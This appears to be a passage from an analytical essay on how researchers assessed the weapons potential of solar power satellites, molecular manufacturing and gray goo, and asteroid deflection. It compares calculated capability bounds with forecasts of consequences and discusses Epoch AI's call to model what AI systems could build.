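Bain's report was a short survey. The programme then paid for a longer study, which J. Peter Vajk, Robert Salkeld and three co-authors completed in December 1980 for the consultancy Science Applications. Eric Drexler was among the experts they thanked for technical advice.

They began with six assumptions:

1. The United States would want the satellites for energy and would design them as civilian machines, though the government might take them over in an emergency.
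2. It would be among the first countries to commit itself to developing them.
3. The builders would sell finished satellites outright to utilities and government agencies, including foreign ones, and would then have no control over them.
4. From about 1990, many countries would have people and spacecraft in orbit.
5. Other countries would match any American technology within a few years.
6. Anything that anyone could deploy in the next fifty years already existed, at least as a concept with a reasonable technical basis.

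The assumption about sales is the most useful of these, because it stopped the authors from relying on the good intentions of whoever built the satellites. They also concentrated on a programme led by the United States alone, because they thought an international one would be easier to make acceptable. The expectation of crowded orbits was a consequence forecast, and a poor one. China did not launch an astronaut until 2003, and Japan has never launched one on its own rocket. The weakness of the sixth assumption, which chlorofluorocarbons illustrate, is that nobody can list a mechanism that nobody has thought of. But without some such rule, a study of the next fifty years could never finish its list of weapons.

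Vajk and colleagues then listed what they called military adapters, add-on equipment that would make the system more useful to armed forces. Some are weapons, such as projectiles, lasers and particle beams. Others are radars, telescopes, navigation beacons and transmitters for broadcasting over a wide area. The list also includes a laboratory for chemical and biological warfare.

To apply the list, they divided the whole system into its parts, from the launch sites to the joints in the satellite's frame, and gave each part a row in a matrix. Vajk and colleagues recorded two kinds of threat in each row. A technological threat was a military function that the part could perform, and an institutional threat was a way of using it to coerce another country, for instance by cutting off its electricity. Beside the threats they put possible safeguards. This is a simplified selection from the rows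 in Vajk and colleagues:

| Part of the system | Possible military uses | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter and beam, unmodified | None | None |
| Launch vehicles, unmodified | Military transport; placing and repairing satellites | Space surveillance, rules on how close spacecraft may come, inspectors |
| Beam with an added control box | Jamming, attacks on satellites, irradiating the ground | Two-key controls, electronic countermeasures, inspectors |
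| Added laser or particle-beam weapon | Missile defence, attacks on satellites, irradiating the ground | Hardening, decoys, inspectors |

In the reference design, a pilot signal from the receiver on the ground would keep the satellite's many transmitters in step, so that the beam returned to the place the signal came from. A control box would keep the transmitters in step without the pilot signal and let the operators choose the target. Whether anyone could build one depended on the details of the final design.

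The matrix shows no threat from the unmodified beam, but Bain thought that operators could jam radio during normal operation. Vajk and colleagues held that jamming would require deliberate changes to the hardware. The two reports may largely agree on the engineering and differ on whether a given change counts as a setting or a modification. An assessment of an "unmodified" machine is therefore of little use unless it specifies what operators can change from the control room.

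Vajk and colleagues reached a reassuring conclusion about the power beam. The only overt threat they found in the system as designed was that its ordinary vehicles could seize other countries' satellites. Armed forces could also use its capacity to carry far more people and equipment into high orbit than any existing system. The study's conclusions about what a large electricity supply in orbit would make possible were alarming. Somebody who added weapons could turn the system into a defence against ballistic missiles, a carrier for anti-satellite weapons, or a base for dropping conventional or nuclear warheads on the Earth.

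The most alarming part of the system may have been its cargo tugs, whose danger nobody would have found by studying only the power satellites. These electric craft would carry material from low orbit to the building site in high orbit, taking about six months for a round trip. Vajk and colleagues calculated that each would have 260 or 610 megawatts of power on board, depending on the type of solar cell, enough for a threatening laser or particle beam. The tugs would circle the whole globe and spend most of their time at lower altitudes, typically 1,000 to 5,000 kilometres from important targets. A beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the same beam would be a hundred times more intense from 3,580 kilometres than from geostationary orbit.

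An attacker might not need access to a satellite. Vajk and colleagues described a "Pied Piper box" that somebody could hide in an enemy city, where it would imitate the pilot signal and attract a power beam. A single beam would be too weak to do much except frighten people, but they warned that many together could reach "incendiary levels". If all 60 satellites could send their full intensity to one place, the total would be about 1.4 watts per square centimetre, or ten times the intensity of sunlight. That exaggerates the danger, since some satellites would be far from overhead or below the horizon, and the attacker would need the codes that protected each pilot signal. Even so, the fleet could clearly exceed the upper bound calculated for one satellite.

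### Inspectors in orbit

Vajk and colleagues thought that answering each threat separately would never satisfy the critics, because somebody could always think of another and use it as an excuse to stop the programme. As a general solution, they proposed that international inspectors live aboard every power satellite.

Vajk and colleagues argued that occasional visits by inspectors would not be enough, because a country could hide a battery of lasers in deep space, beyond tracking range, and connect it to a satellite's power supply in a crisis. A resident team could be as small as four people, one for each eight-hour shift and a supervisor. At the midpoint of construction, with 30 satellites in orbit, that would mean 120 inspectors on the satellites alone. The teams would inspect at random, aided by automatic alarms. If someone secretly bolted weapons to the frame, Vajk and colleagues explained,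 a computer could detect that the thrusters had to burn for longer to move the heavier satellite.

The inspectors would also need their own spacecraft and radio links, so that the operators could not find a "reasonable" excuse to keep them out during an emergency. Vajk and colleagues wanted them to have free access to blueprints, with roving teams making surprise checks on the resident teams. Any country that felt threatened could take part.

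In one respect, these inspectors would have had an easier job than the mine inspectors Lilienthal's board considered in 1946, because they could compare the machine with its drawings, and an unexplained laser would itself be a violation. The control box would be harder to detect because it might weigh almost nothing beside a 50,000-tonne satellite. The thruster alarm would therefore miss it, and the inspectors would have to understand the electronics well enough to recognise it.

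Vajk and colleagues accepted that once a war began, the combatants would ignore the inspectors. They therefore thought the satellites might still need weapons for self-defence, and suggested lasers too weak to burn anything beyond a few hundred kilometres. They ranked the safeguards by how provocative each would be, with anti-satellite weapons near the top, resident inspectors in the middle and treaties near the bottom. They left open whether armed forces would inevitably use the satellites if there were no inspectors.

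The Department of Energy's satellite power office, which had an interest in the outcome, commissioned the study through the company that had employed Bain. The study's stated aim was to find ways of giving "convincing assurances" that nobody was using the satellites for military purposes and that they were no easier to attack than other power stations. Glaser, who had invented the concept, was one of the reviewers of the first draft. Vajk and colleagues concluded that a well-chosen combination of safeguards could mitigate every threat they had found.

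The least reliable conclusion is that safeguards could probably reduce the threat to "acceptable levels", because the authors had no measure of what was acceptable. Their main comparison set a low bar, with Vajk and colleagues pointing out that any foreseeable non-nuclear weapon on the satellites would be less threatening than the nuclear arsenals that already existed. They also worked entirely from unclassified material, as *Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) records, so secret progress on laser weapons could have made their estimates too low. The beam intensity and the list of possible weapons are more reliable. Anyone can check the intensity with the formula, and the list ran against the sponsor's interest, so the authors had little reason to pad it.

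### Power needs in 2030

Bain also forecast in his report that the planned 300 gigawatts would be 7.5 to 10 percent of the power the United States would need in 2030, which implies a total of 3,000 to 4,000 gigawatts. The country had about 600 gigawatts of generating capacity in 1981 and has roughly 1,300 now. Developers added 53 gigawatts in 2025 and planned a record 86 for 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). If they added 86 gigawatts every year through 2030 and closed no old plants, the total would reach about 1,700 gigawatts, a little over half the 3,000 that Bain's forecast implies.

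The forecast would have looked reasonable in 1978, because it required growth of 3 to 4 percent a year, about half the country's usual rate before the oil embargo. But small errors in a growth rate compound over fifty years, and the rate depended on fuel prices, the efficiency of refrigerators, the decline of heavy industry and many other things that engineers could not calculate.

Nobody has had to correct Bain's beam calculation, which needs only four quantities and a law of physics. The comparison with the demand forecast favors it slightly, because Bain calculated only how strong the beam would be if somebody built the antenna. Nobody did, so events could not prove him wrong. The demand forecast could be checked against events because it was about a real country in a particular year. Government needs some forecasts of that kind, since Congress could not have used a correct figure for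 the beam to decide whether to buy the satellites.

The Office of Technology Assessment dealt with the uncertainty more carefully. It considered three levels of US electricity demand in 2030, equivalent to about 2.2, 5.9 and 8.8 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. Use is now a little over 4 trillion. The office drew a separate conclusion for each level, which made even so wide a range useful. If the country could go on burning coal, it would have no use for power satellites at the lowest level of demand, might use up to 60 gigawatts at the middle one, and could use 100 to 200 at the highest. Members of Congress could see from this that the case for the satellites depended on high demand or a retreat from coal.

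The office's view of the satellites as military targets also depended partly on forecasts of electricity demand, whereas the intensity of the beam did not. An enemy has more reason to attack satellites that supply a fifth of a country's electricity than satellites that supply a fiftieth. The office thought that the share was unlikely to exceed 10 to 20 percent in the next fifty years, and that other power stations could make up the loss if governments kept the share within that range.

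### Weapons and land in one table

Congress's assessors considered military questions alongside costs, health, land and public opinion. Three of them described the work in *Assessing the Solar Power Satellite* (Williamson, Weisburd and Wasserman, 1981), published in *Space Solar Power Review*. They called it "fundamentally different from the assessment of current technology" because so many details were still unsettled. Their office therefore compared four possible systems instead of treating the reference design as final.

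One table in the office's report lists both land use and weapons potential, which are connected. A receiver for the reference design would take up 174 square kilometres, including a buffer zone. A satellite that sent its power by infrared laser would need only 0.6 square kilometres, so finding a site would be much easier. But the short wavelength that allows a smaller receiver also concentrates the beam. If a satellite in geostationary orbit sent 500 megawatts through a ten-metre mirror at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, with perfect optics and no losses in the air, the spot would be about 45 metres across and more than 200 times as intense as sunlight.

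The office listed the laser version as a possible direct weapon against missiles, satellites and ground targets, though it thought a laser built to deliver power would first need considerable modification. It considered the microwave design "technically unsuited to constitute an efficient weapon". Like Vajk and colleagues, who had warned that their findings applied to one design and that others needed equally thorough study, the office worried more about the satellites' supporting systems. Large launch vehicles were perhaps the most direct military benefit, because a country with a fleet of them could put military equipment into orbit very quickly in a crisis.

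The Office of Technology Assessment also considered what people might believe about the satellites. Its summary of health effects includes the psychological effects of the beam as a weapon, and it suggested that governments might need to agree on inspections or design limits even for a satellite with no military value, if other countries believed it was a threat. It also expected that a national government would be far more likely to use its satellites for military purposes than a private company or an international consortium would. These consequence forecasts bear on whether a safeguard would satisfy anyone, which Bain's formula could not settle.

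The office also relied on law, noting that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited using the satellites for missile defence. That prohibition ended when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### After 1981

The government's research programme stopped when it received no funds for the 1982 fiscal year. NASA had estimated that the first satellite would require $102.4 billion of investment over 22 years, in 1977 dollars, and that each further one would cost $11.3 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the real total was likely to be significantly higher, and that no commercial satellite would be ready before 2005 to 2015 even if work began at once. Military objections were part of the public debate, but cost and doubtful demand were enough to end the programme.

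Ground-based solar power has since grown without the satellites. The Energy Information Administration puts the output of large US solar plants at 290 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about as much as six or seven of the satellites would have produced running continuously. The office said in 1981 that cheap storage could allow ground-based solar power to compete with the satellites for round-the-clock supply. Batteries made up 28 percent of the capacity that developers planned to add in 2026.

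Interest in power from space has returned as launches have become cheaper. It is unclear whether anyone has examined the plans of 2024 to 2026 part by part, as Vajk and colleagues did for the reference design. Governments may have done so in secret. *Space based solar power*, a paper by the British engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, covers hostile states, hijacked controls and attacks on the satellites. The 1978 figures cannot replace a new assessment, because some of the new designs are so different. Aetherflux, an American company that announced its plans in 2024, intends to send power down by infrared laser from low orbit, which makes the wavelength and the distance in the formula much smaller.

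## Molecular manufacturing, 1981 to the present

In 1981 Eric Drexler, one of the experts Vajk and colleagues thanked for advice on power satellites, published a proposal for machines that would build things by placing molecules. Such a machine would hold one reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press it into place, a process he later called mechanosynthesis. Chemists, by contrast, usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random until the right ones react.

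Drexler called such a machine an assembler and the field nanotechnology, after the nanometre, which is a millionth of a millimetre, or the width of a few atoms. Other researchers then used the word nanotechnology for fine particles, coatings and small transistors. Drexler therefore began to call the long-term goal molecular manufacturing, as he explained in *Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2003).

The 1981 paper suggested starting with proteins, since cells already use them as machinery. Nobody could predict how natural proteins fold, but Drexler argued that engineers didn't need to understand every protein, because they could choose to work with the predictable ones.

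He later named this way of working exploratory engineering. A design in ordinary engineering leads to a product, while one in exploratory engineering, according to *Exploratory Engineering* (Nesov, 2010), leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler describing the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", which he contrasts with "the time-bound consequences of human actions". This is close to the difference between a capability assessment and a consequence forecast.

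### Rocketry before large rockets

Drexler compares his work with early rocketry. In the early 20th century, nobody had the engineering and metalworking skills to build a large rocket, but physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure. He writes, in a passage in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), that the engineers who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

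The central calculation fits on one line:

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀/m₁ is its weight with full tanks divided by its weight with empty ones. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh eight or nine times as much full as empty. Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre a second, which raises the ratio to about 12,000. Nobody in 1903 could build either rocket, but the gunpowder one would remain out of reach even with better engineering.

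*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, recounts that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, made this argument in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Nobody could have used his rocket equation to predict the world war and superpower rivalry that paid for the rockets, or that the first satellite would go up in 1957.

Drexler accepted the same limit on his own work. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what advances to expect by 2010 if the government supported the field generously. Drexler replied that he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not the progress of a research programme with a series of challenges ahead of it. But he did make a forecast in a letter to readers of *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a new edition of his first book. Drexler (2006) wrote that such abilities "may arrive sooner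 than most would expect", which looks like a poor forecast twenty years later.

### What *Nanosystems* calculated

The detailed case is in Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Its designs use diamond-like solids because stiff parts are easier to position accurately. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists abilities that the book describes as physically possible and practically realizable, including placing reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, performing more than a million operations per second with each device, and making a kilogram of products in under three hours.

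Two rules kept the designs conservative by excluding any device that would break a physical law, such as a perpetual-motion machine, and any device that needs a material stronger than accepted physical models allow, even if a better material may be found later. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes both rules and the book's stated aim of describing "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with physically possible devices.

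The computers in *Nanosystems* work by sliding tiny rods past each other, like a mechanical calculator. Drexler expected electronic computers of that size to be much faster, but he could analyse rods more reliably, and a slow computer that would work was enough to set a lower bound on what molecular manufacturing could do.

Engineers also leave margins in case an estimate is wrong. The tip of a molecular arm jitters with heat, by an average distance of about

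x = √(kT/s)

where k is a constant of nature (Boltzmann's constant), T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. For an arm with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre at room temperature, x is about 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the distance between two neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. If the real arm turned out four times less stiff, the jitter would only double.

A margin of this kind protects against errors in quantities the designer has considered, but not against molecules reacting in ways nobody expected. Drexler's critics later concentrated on such reactions.

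### Gray goo

Drexler considered misuse and accidents early on. His popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, warned that governments could use assemblers to build arsenals quickly. It also described a small, tough, self-copying machine that fed on living things and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the gray goo problem. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine.

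Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, responded with calculations in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He looked for an upper bound on how fast such machines could consume all life on Earth.

He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed it down, one machine could turn the carbon in every living thing into copies in about two hours.

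Some obvious obstacles turned out to be weak. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take almost a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million places. Shortages of certain elements, especially sulphur, could slow copying by a factor of up to 41 for the designs of the time, though a careful designer could probably avoid the scarcest elements.

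Waste heat was a much stronger limit. Rearranging molecules releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more. Freitas concentrated on the last doubling, in which the machines consume the remaining half of the biosphere. The shortest time it can take is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature, S is the sunlight that the surface absorbs, σ is a constant of nature, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. If the machines work faster, t falls and T has to rise. Keeping up the two-hour pace to the end would heat the surface to more than 3,000°C, which would burn the machines' food and melt or burn the machines.

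The result depends heavily on how much heat the machines release for each kilogram they build. These are Freitas's rounded figures for two cases, converted from seconds:

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

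The paper's best-known conclusion comes from the top of the middle column. Machines that warmed the planet by 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect. To stay hidden, machines would have to slow down when they made up only about a thousandth of one percent of the mass of living things.

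The last column is less comforting. Drexler had calculated that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, with nearly reversible steps. Freitas set this case aside because nobody had a design for it and because natural enzymes, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon that plants fix. His argument is reasonable for early machines, but the 20-month figure fails as an upper bound on what anyone could ever do because it assumes an attacker with inefficient technology.

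### Infrared satellites and dragnets

Freitas based his recommendations on the heat the machines would give off. He wanted satellites to scan the Earth's whole surface in infrared for unexplained hotspots, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves, though computer simulations of them could continue.

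The defence would use small robots that cannot copy themselves, so they could not become a second plague. Governments would make them in advance and keep them ready. Freitas thought the defenders would have an advantage while the attacking machines were still multiplying, since disabling a complex machine usually takes less energy and material than building one.

His own "gray dust" case shows how much depends on that preparation. In this scenario, airborne machines live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. He calculated that after 1.85 days they could dim the Sun by one percent, about the least that instruments of the day could detect, and that 3.5 hours later they could block it completely. He proposed catching them with a fine net carried by robots launched from a million sites, about one for each town, but one sweep of the atmosphere would take around 24 hours. Very sensitive dust monitors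 might give an earlier warning, but the abstract's statement that every scenario appears to allow early detection is still optimistic about this one.

Heat would also give little warning of an attack meant to kill people rather than digest the biosphere. By Freitas's figures, about 40 grams of machines inside a person could kill in one second. He proposed that monitoring robots check every cell in the body once a day, so the defender would also need molecular manufacturing.

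Joy disliked the idea of a defensive shield. In *Wired* he had warned that such a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere, and he complained about a "nanoshield" again after reading Freitas. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, replied that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and mainly hold back the responsible groups working on defences. This disagreement depends on who would obey a ban, which the calculations about heat cannot show, and Freitas and Merkle were guessing about that as much as Joy was.

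The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, drew up voluntary safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000, with a rule against building replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Biologists have since faced a similar question about whether to build mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image molecules that could also multiply on their own.

### A factory that stays on the desk

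In 2004 Chris Phoenix, research director of the advocacy group Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler published *Safe exponential manufacturing*. They argued that cheap manufacturing does not require a free-living replicator. A factory bolted to a desk could hold vast numbers of molecular machines, each doing one job, like the robots in a car plant. It would need prepared chemicals and a power supply, and it could not move, eat plants or evolve. Drexler had already worked out such a system in *Nanosystems*, and he later described the self-copying assemblers of his first book as needlessly complex and inefficient.

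The factory could still multiply if people wanted it to. A factory that made its own weight in three hours could produce the parts for another, and if the number doubled every three hours, there could be 256 after a day. But people would have to supply the chemicals and put each factory to work, so the growth would stop if they stopped doing either.

The argument is a reason to think an accident much less likely, but it applies less to misuse, because a factory that can build almost anything might also build a free-living replicator. Phoenix and Drexler accepted this, though they thought building one would be very difficult and offer little reward. They wanted governments to prohibit such machines, and expected ordinary weapons to be the larger problem because armed forces would pay for them.

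Altmann examined that problem in his 2006 book *Military Nanotechnology*, where he applied the criteria of preventive arms control to military uses of nanotechnology, most of which seemed possible within a couple of decades. New chemical and biological weapons, very small robots, and armed robots that act without a human controller did badly by these criteria, while sensors that warn of biological agents did well. He recommended limiting types of weapon regardless of how they were made. That way, negotiators would not have to define nanotechnology, a term that by then covered both sunscreen and assemblers, and the limits would make sense even if nobody ever built an assembler.

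### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle quoted this alongside his remark a year earlier that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong".

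Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction involves around ten atoms in a very small space, and an assembler that controlled them all would need more fingers than could fit there. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

Drexler replied that his machines would not have fingers. According to Rintamaki, Drexler argued that a tool needs to control only about three atoms, and he cited experiments in which researchers had already placed single atoms. A cell's protein-making machinery also assembles molecules in a set order without gripping every atom.

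The two men's last exchange, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, appeared in the magazine of the American Chemical Society with an introduction by Baum (2003). By then Smalley had a better objection. He accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they do it in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals. Outside water, he argued, an assembler would need another chemistry, and pushing two molecules together does not ensure they react in the desired way. Drexler answered that *Nanosystems* describes such a chemistry, in which the machine's parts guide selected reactive molecules in a vacuum. Smalley was not persuaded, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway nanobots.

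Smalley had the harder case to make, because proving assemblers impossible required a limit that applied to every possible design, while Drexler needed only one design that works. A 2003 experiment weakened the claim about sticky fingers. Japanese researchers cooled a silicon surface to 78 kelvins, lifted single atoms off it with the tip of a microscope and put atoms back. Rintamaki, an enthusiast who hopes to repeat the experiment, considers it among the most important in the field's history.

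The later objection has held up better. Moving a silicon atom on a silicon crystal is far from a general method for building machine parts, and an error that a microscope operator can tolerate would ruin a product made of billions of atoms. In a discussion of the Soft Machines blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, one participant complained that Drexler's book "doesn't go into sufficient detail on diamond-based nanotech", let alone on other materials.

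Phoenix wrote that scientists who could not find a specific error in the calculations should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the idea impossible, but it leaves the lower bound unproved, because a design with an untested chemical step shows only what could be done if that step works.

### The 2006 review

Congress asked the National Research Council to review the US government's nanotechnology programme, and the resulting report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), considered molecular manufacturing. The committee found that nobody could reliably predict the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Theorists could calculate how complex and perfect the products might be, but not predict this with confidence. The committee also could not say which research path would lead to such systems.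 It recommended funding experiments that would connect the abstract models to real results.

Both camps could find support in the report. Drexler welcomed it as the first informed judgment by a competent committee in twenty years. If Smalley had been right, one might have expected the committee to find a law of physics that ruled out molecular manufacturing, and it had found none. But it had declined to endorse the numbers in *Nanosystems*.

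A lower bound on a technology's performance can be correct even when the range it will eventually reach cannot be predicted. A committee in 1903 could not have predicted the performance of the rockets of 1969, but Tsiolkovsky's calculation would still have been correct. The criticism is stronger where it concerns reactions and error rates, because the lower bound also depends on them. Tsiolkovsky knew the energy in his fuels from measurement, while Drexler had to estimate the behaviour of reactions that nobody had carried out in that way.

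### No route from here to there

Other critics complained that a design can be self-consistent and obey physics and still give little evidence that anyone can build it. A large rocket needed bigger and better versions of things metalworkers already made, but nobody had made an assembler of any size outside living cells, and building one might require another assembler.

In a chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler worked backwards from the final diamond-like systems to simpler, softer ones that operate in liquid, then to blocks of folded protein or similar molecules that chemists might be able to make. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes further routes that use scanning probe microscopes, which feel or move single atoms with a fine tip. Supporters add that with so many routes, at least one will probably be free of a fatal flaw. This argument is weaker than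 it would be if the routes were independent, because most of them end in the same untested chemistry.

Money is another obstacle. *Theoretical Applied Science* credits Tim May, a former Intel physicist, with pointing out a "product desert" between today's tools and nanotechnology. Chipmakers could sell each generation of chips to fund the next, but a partly developed assembler might have no buyers. The lack of intermediate products is evidence about whether and when molecular manufacturing might arrive, but not about what it could do. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know about both.

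### Nordmann's "If and Then"

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit of argument in *If and Then*, a paper mainly about ethical debates over using nanotechnology to enhance human beings. A writer begins by saying that if some technology became possible, certain consequences would follow. By the end of the sentence the "if" has dropped out, and the consequences seem to need attention now. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical concern on imaginary futures and drew it away from technologies that people were developing.

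The history of gray goo partly supports his view. According to Drexler, *Engines of Creation* had explained why sensibly designed assemblers would be harmless, but films and novels depicted only the monstrous ones. He says that the leaders of the US nanotechnology programme then dismissed the entire subject to calm the public, and that molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for about a decade. Drexler was hardly neutral, but if he is right, describing the worst the technology could do made it harder to study whether it would work at all.

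Exploratory engineering can avoid the mistake if its users state the condition each result depends on and match the burden of each precaution to how likely that condition is. Freitas mostly did so. His proposed moratorium would have required almost nobody to stop work, and the infrared monitoring could have built on satellites that governments were already planning for climate research. He would have introduced direct sampling of land, sea and air only as the pace of development justified it. Building a million launch sites for dragnets in 2000 would have been out of proportion to the likelihood that they would be needed.

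### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler or a desktop molecular factory. Rintamaki divides the route to molecular manufacturing using scanning probe microscopes into five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. In the spring of 2024 he judged that only the first had been reached. IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and others later made a rewritable memory that stores a kilobyte in the positions of atoms, but these are flat patterns. A 2008 theoretical study described a small set of tools for building diamond, and Rintamaki knew of no published experiment directly following it up. In July 2026 Epoch AI still grouped molecular nanotechnology with technologies that have yet to arrive.

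The route through biology has gone further. Chemists fold DNA into designed shapes of a million atoms or more, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Drexler was therefore right in 1981 that people could learn to design proteins without first understanding all the natural ones. No one has yet carried out his proposal to use designed proteins to build machines that build better machines.

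Nobody has confirmed or refuted the lower bound in *Nanosystems* in the 34 years since it was published. Long gaps like this have a precedent, since the first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach orbit. The lack of an assembler is some evidence that building one is hard, but less than it might appear, because so few people have tried.

### Epoch AI asks for more of it

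Some people who study the future of AI expect it to deliver molecular manufacturing. Epoch AI quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI could improve very fast once it automates AI research. But it complains that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the resulting technologies would be to build, which it calls the missing half of the debate.

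Epoch AI proposes that some researchers pick one technology, define it exactly, and state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they run and what robots they control. The researchers would then estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need, and vary the assumptions to see what changes. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks. An older study, *Eternity in six hours*, used exploratory engineering to argue that humanity could launch a project to colonise every galaxy within reach, but it made no explicit assumptions about AI.

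Epoch AI uses a lower bound to answer the possible objection that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own. If a billion AI systems, each only as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could as well, and nobody needs to know how they think to conclude this. If the calculation shows that the expert-level systems would fail, people can at least argue about which extra ability would make the difference.

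The paper's examples of the method's successes are Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communication satellites, which was about 19 years ahead of its time. According to the paper, these examples were chosen to make the point, and a full list of attempts might look much worse.

The proposal goes beyond what Drexler was willing to do in 1992. Epoch AI says the task is more about finding a plausible path than about predicting when a technology will exist, but one version of its last step asks for a length of time. That requires estimating how a research programme would go, including its failed experiments. For molecular manufacturing, the number of experiments may matter more than the number of minds working on the problem. If the work took 1,000 experiments, each of which depended on the one before and took a day on a microscope, it would last almost three years even if the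 AI needed no time to think between them.

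## Asteroid deflection, 1992 to 2026

Asteroid deflection, like the solar power satellite, is a civilian space project that people have also examined as a possible weapon. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, a spacecraft could push it slightly, years in advance, so that it missed. In 1992 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that the same technique could steer an asteroid into the Earth that would otherwise have passed by, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis by Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, traces the worry back to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox.

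### The argument of 1994

Sagan developed the warning with Steven Ostro, who studied asteroids at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would cause a global catastrophe and probably kill more than a billion people. Such an impact happens once every few hundred thousand years, so they put the chance of one in the next century at one in a few thousand. They also gave odds of 5,000 to 1 against anyone discovering such a threat during the 21st century.

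Their case against building deflection systems early has seven premises:

1. The natural danger is real but very rare on a human timescale.
2. A survey of the sky would reveal a large threatening asteroid decades or centuries before impact, so waiting costs almost nothing.
3. Any method that pushes an asteroid off a collision course can push another one onto it. This is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.
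4. Suitable asteroids exist.
5. Rockets, tracking skills and nuclear explosives will spread to many countries.
6. Somebody who has them may be willing to cause a catastrophe, or may cause one by mistake.
7. No safeguard is likely to be reliable enough for a danger on this scale.

They offered numbers for the fourth premise. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids as large as a kilometre, and roughly one of these each century would pass close enough for somebody to divert it into the Earth. The full population was probably about 2,000, which implies a candidate every five years or so once a survey had found them all. Sagan, Ostro and two colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make 1991 OA, one of the best known candidates, hit the Earth in 2070.

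They supported the sixth premise only with examples, such as Hitler's order in 1945 to destroy what Germans would need to survive. They called the annual probability of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. By their figures, misuse is more likely than an impact if its probability exceeds about 1 in 5,000 per century. A probability that high seems easy to believe, but nobody knows how to measure it. The conclusion therefore depends on a forecast of consequences, although engineers can check the third and fourth premises.

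### Pushing an asteroid off course, or onto one

A small push works because it changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun. A forward push puts it on a larger orbit, which takes longer, so it reaches the crossing point late. A backward push makes it early. On a nearly circular orbit, a speed change Δv changes the period P by a fraction

ΔP/P ≈ 3Δv/v

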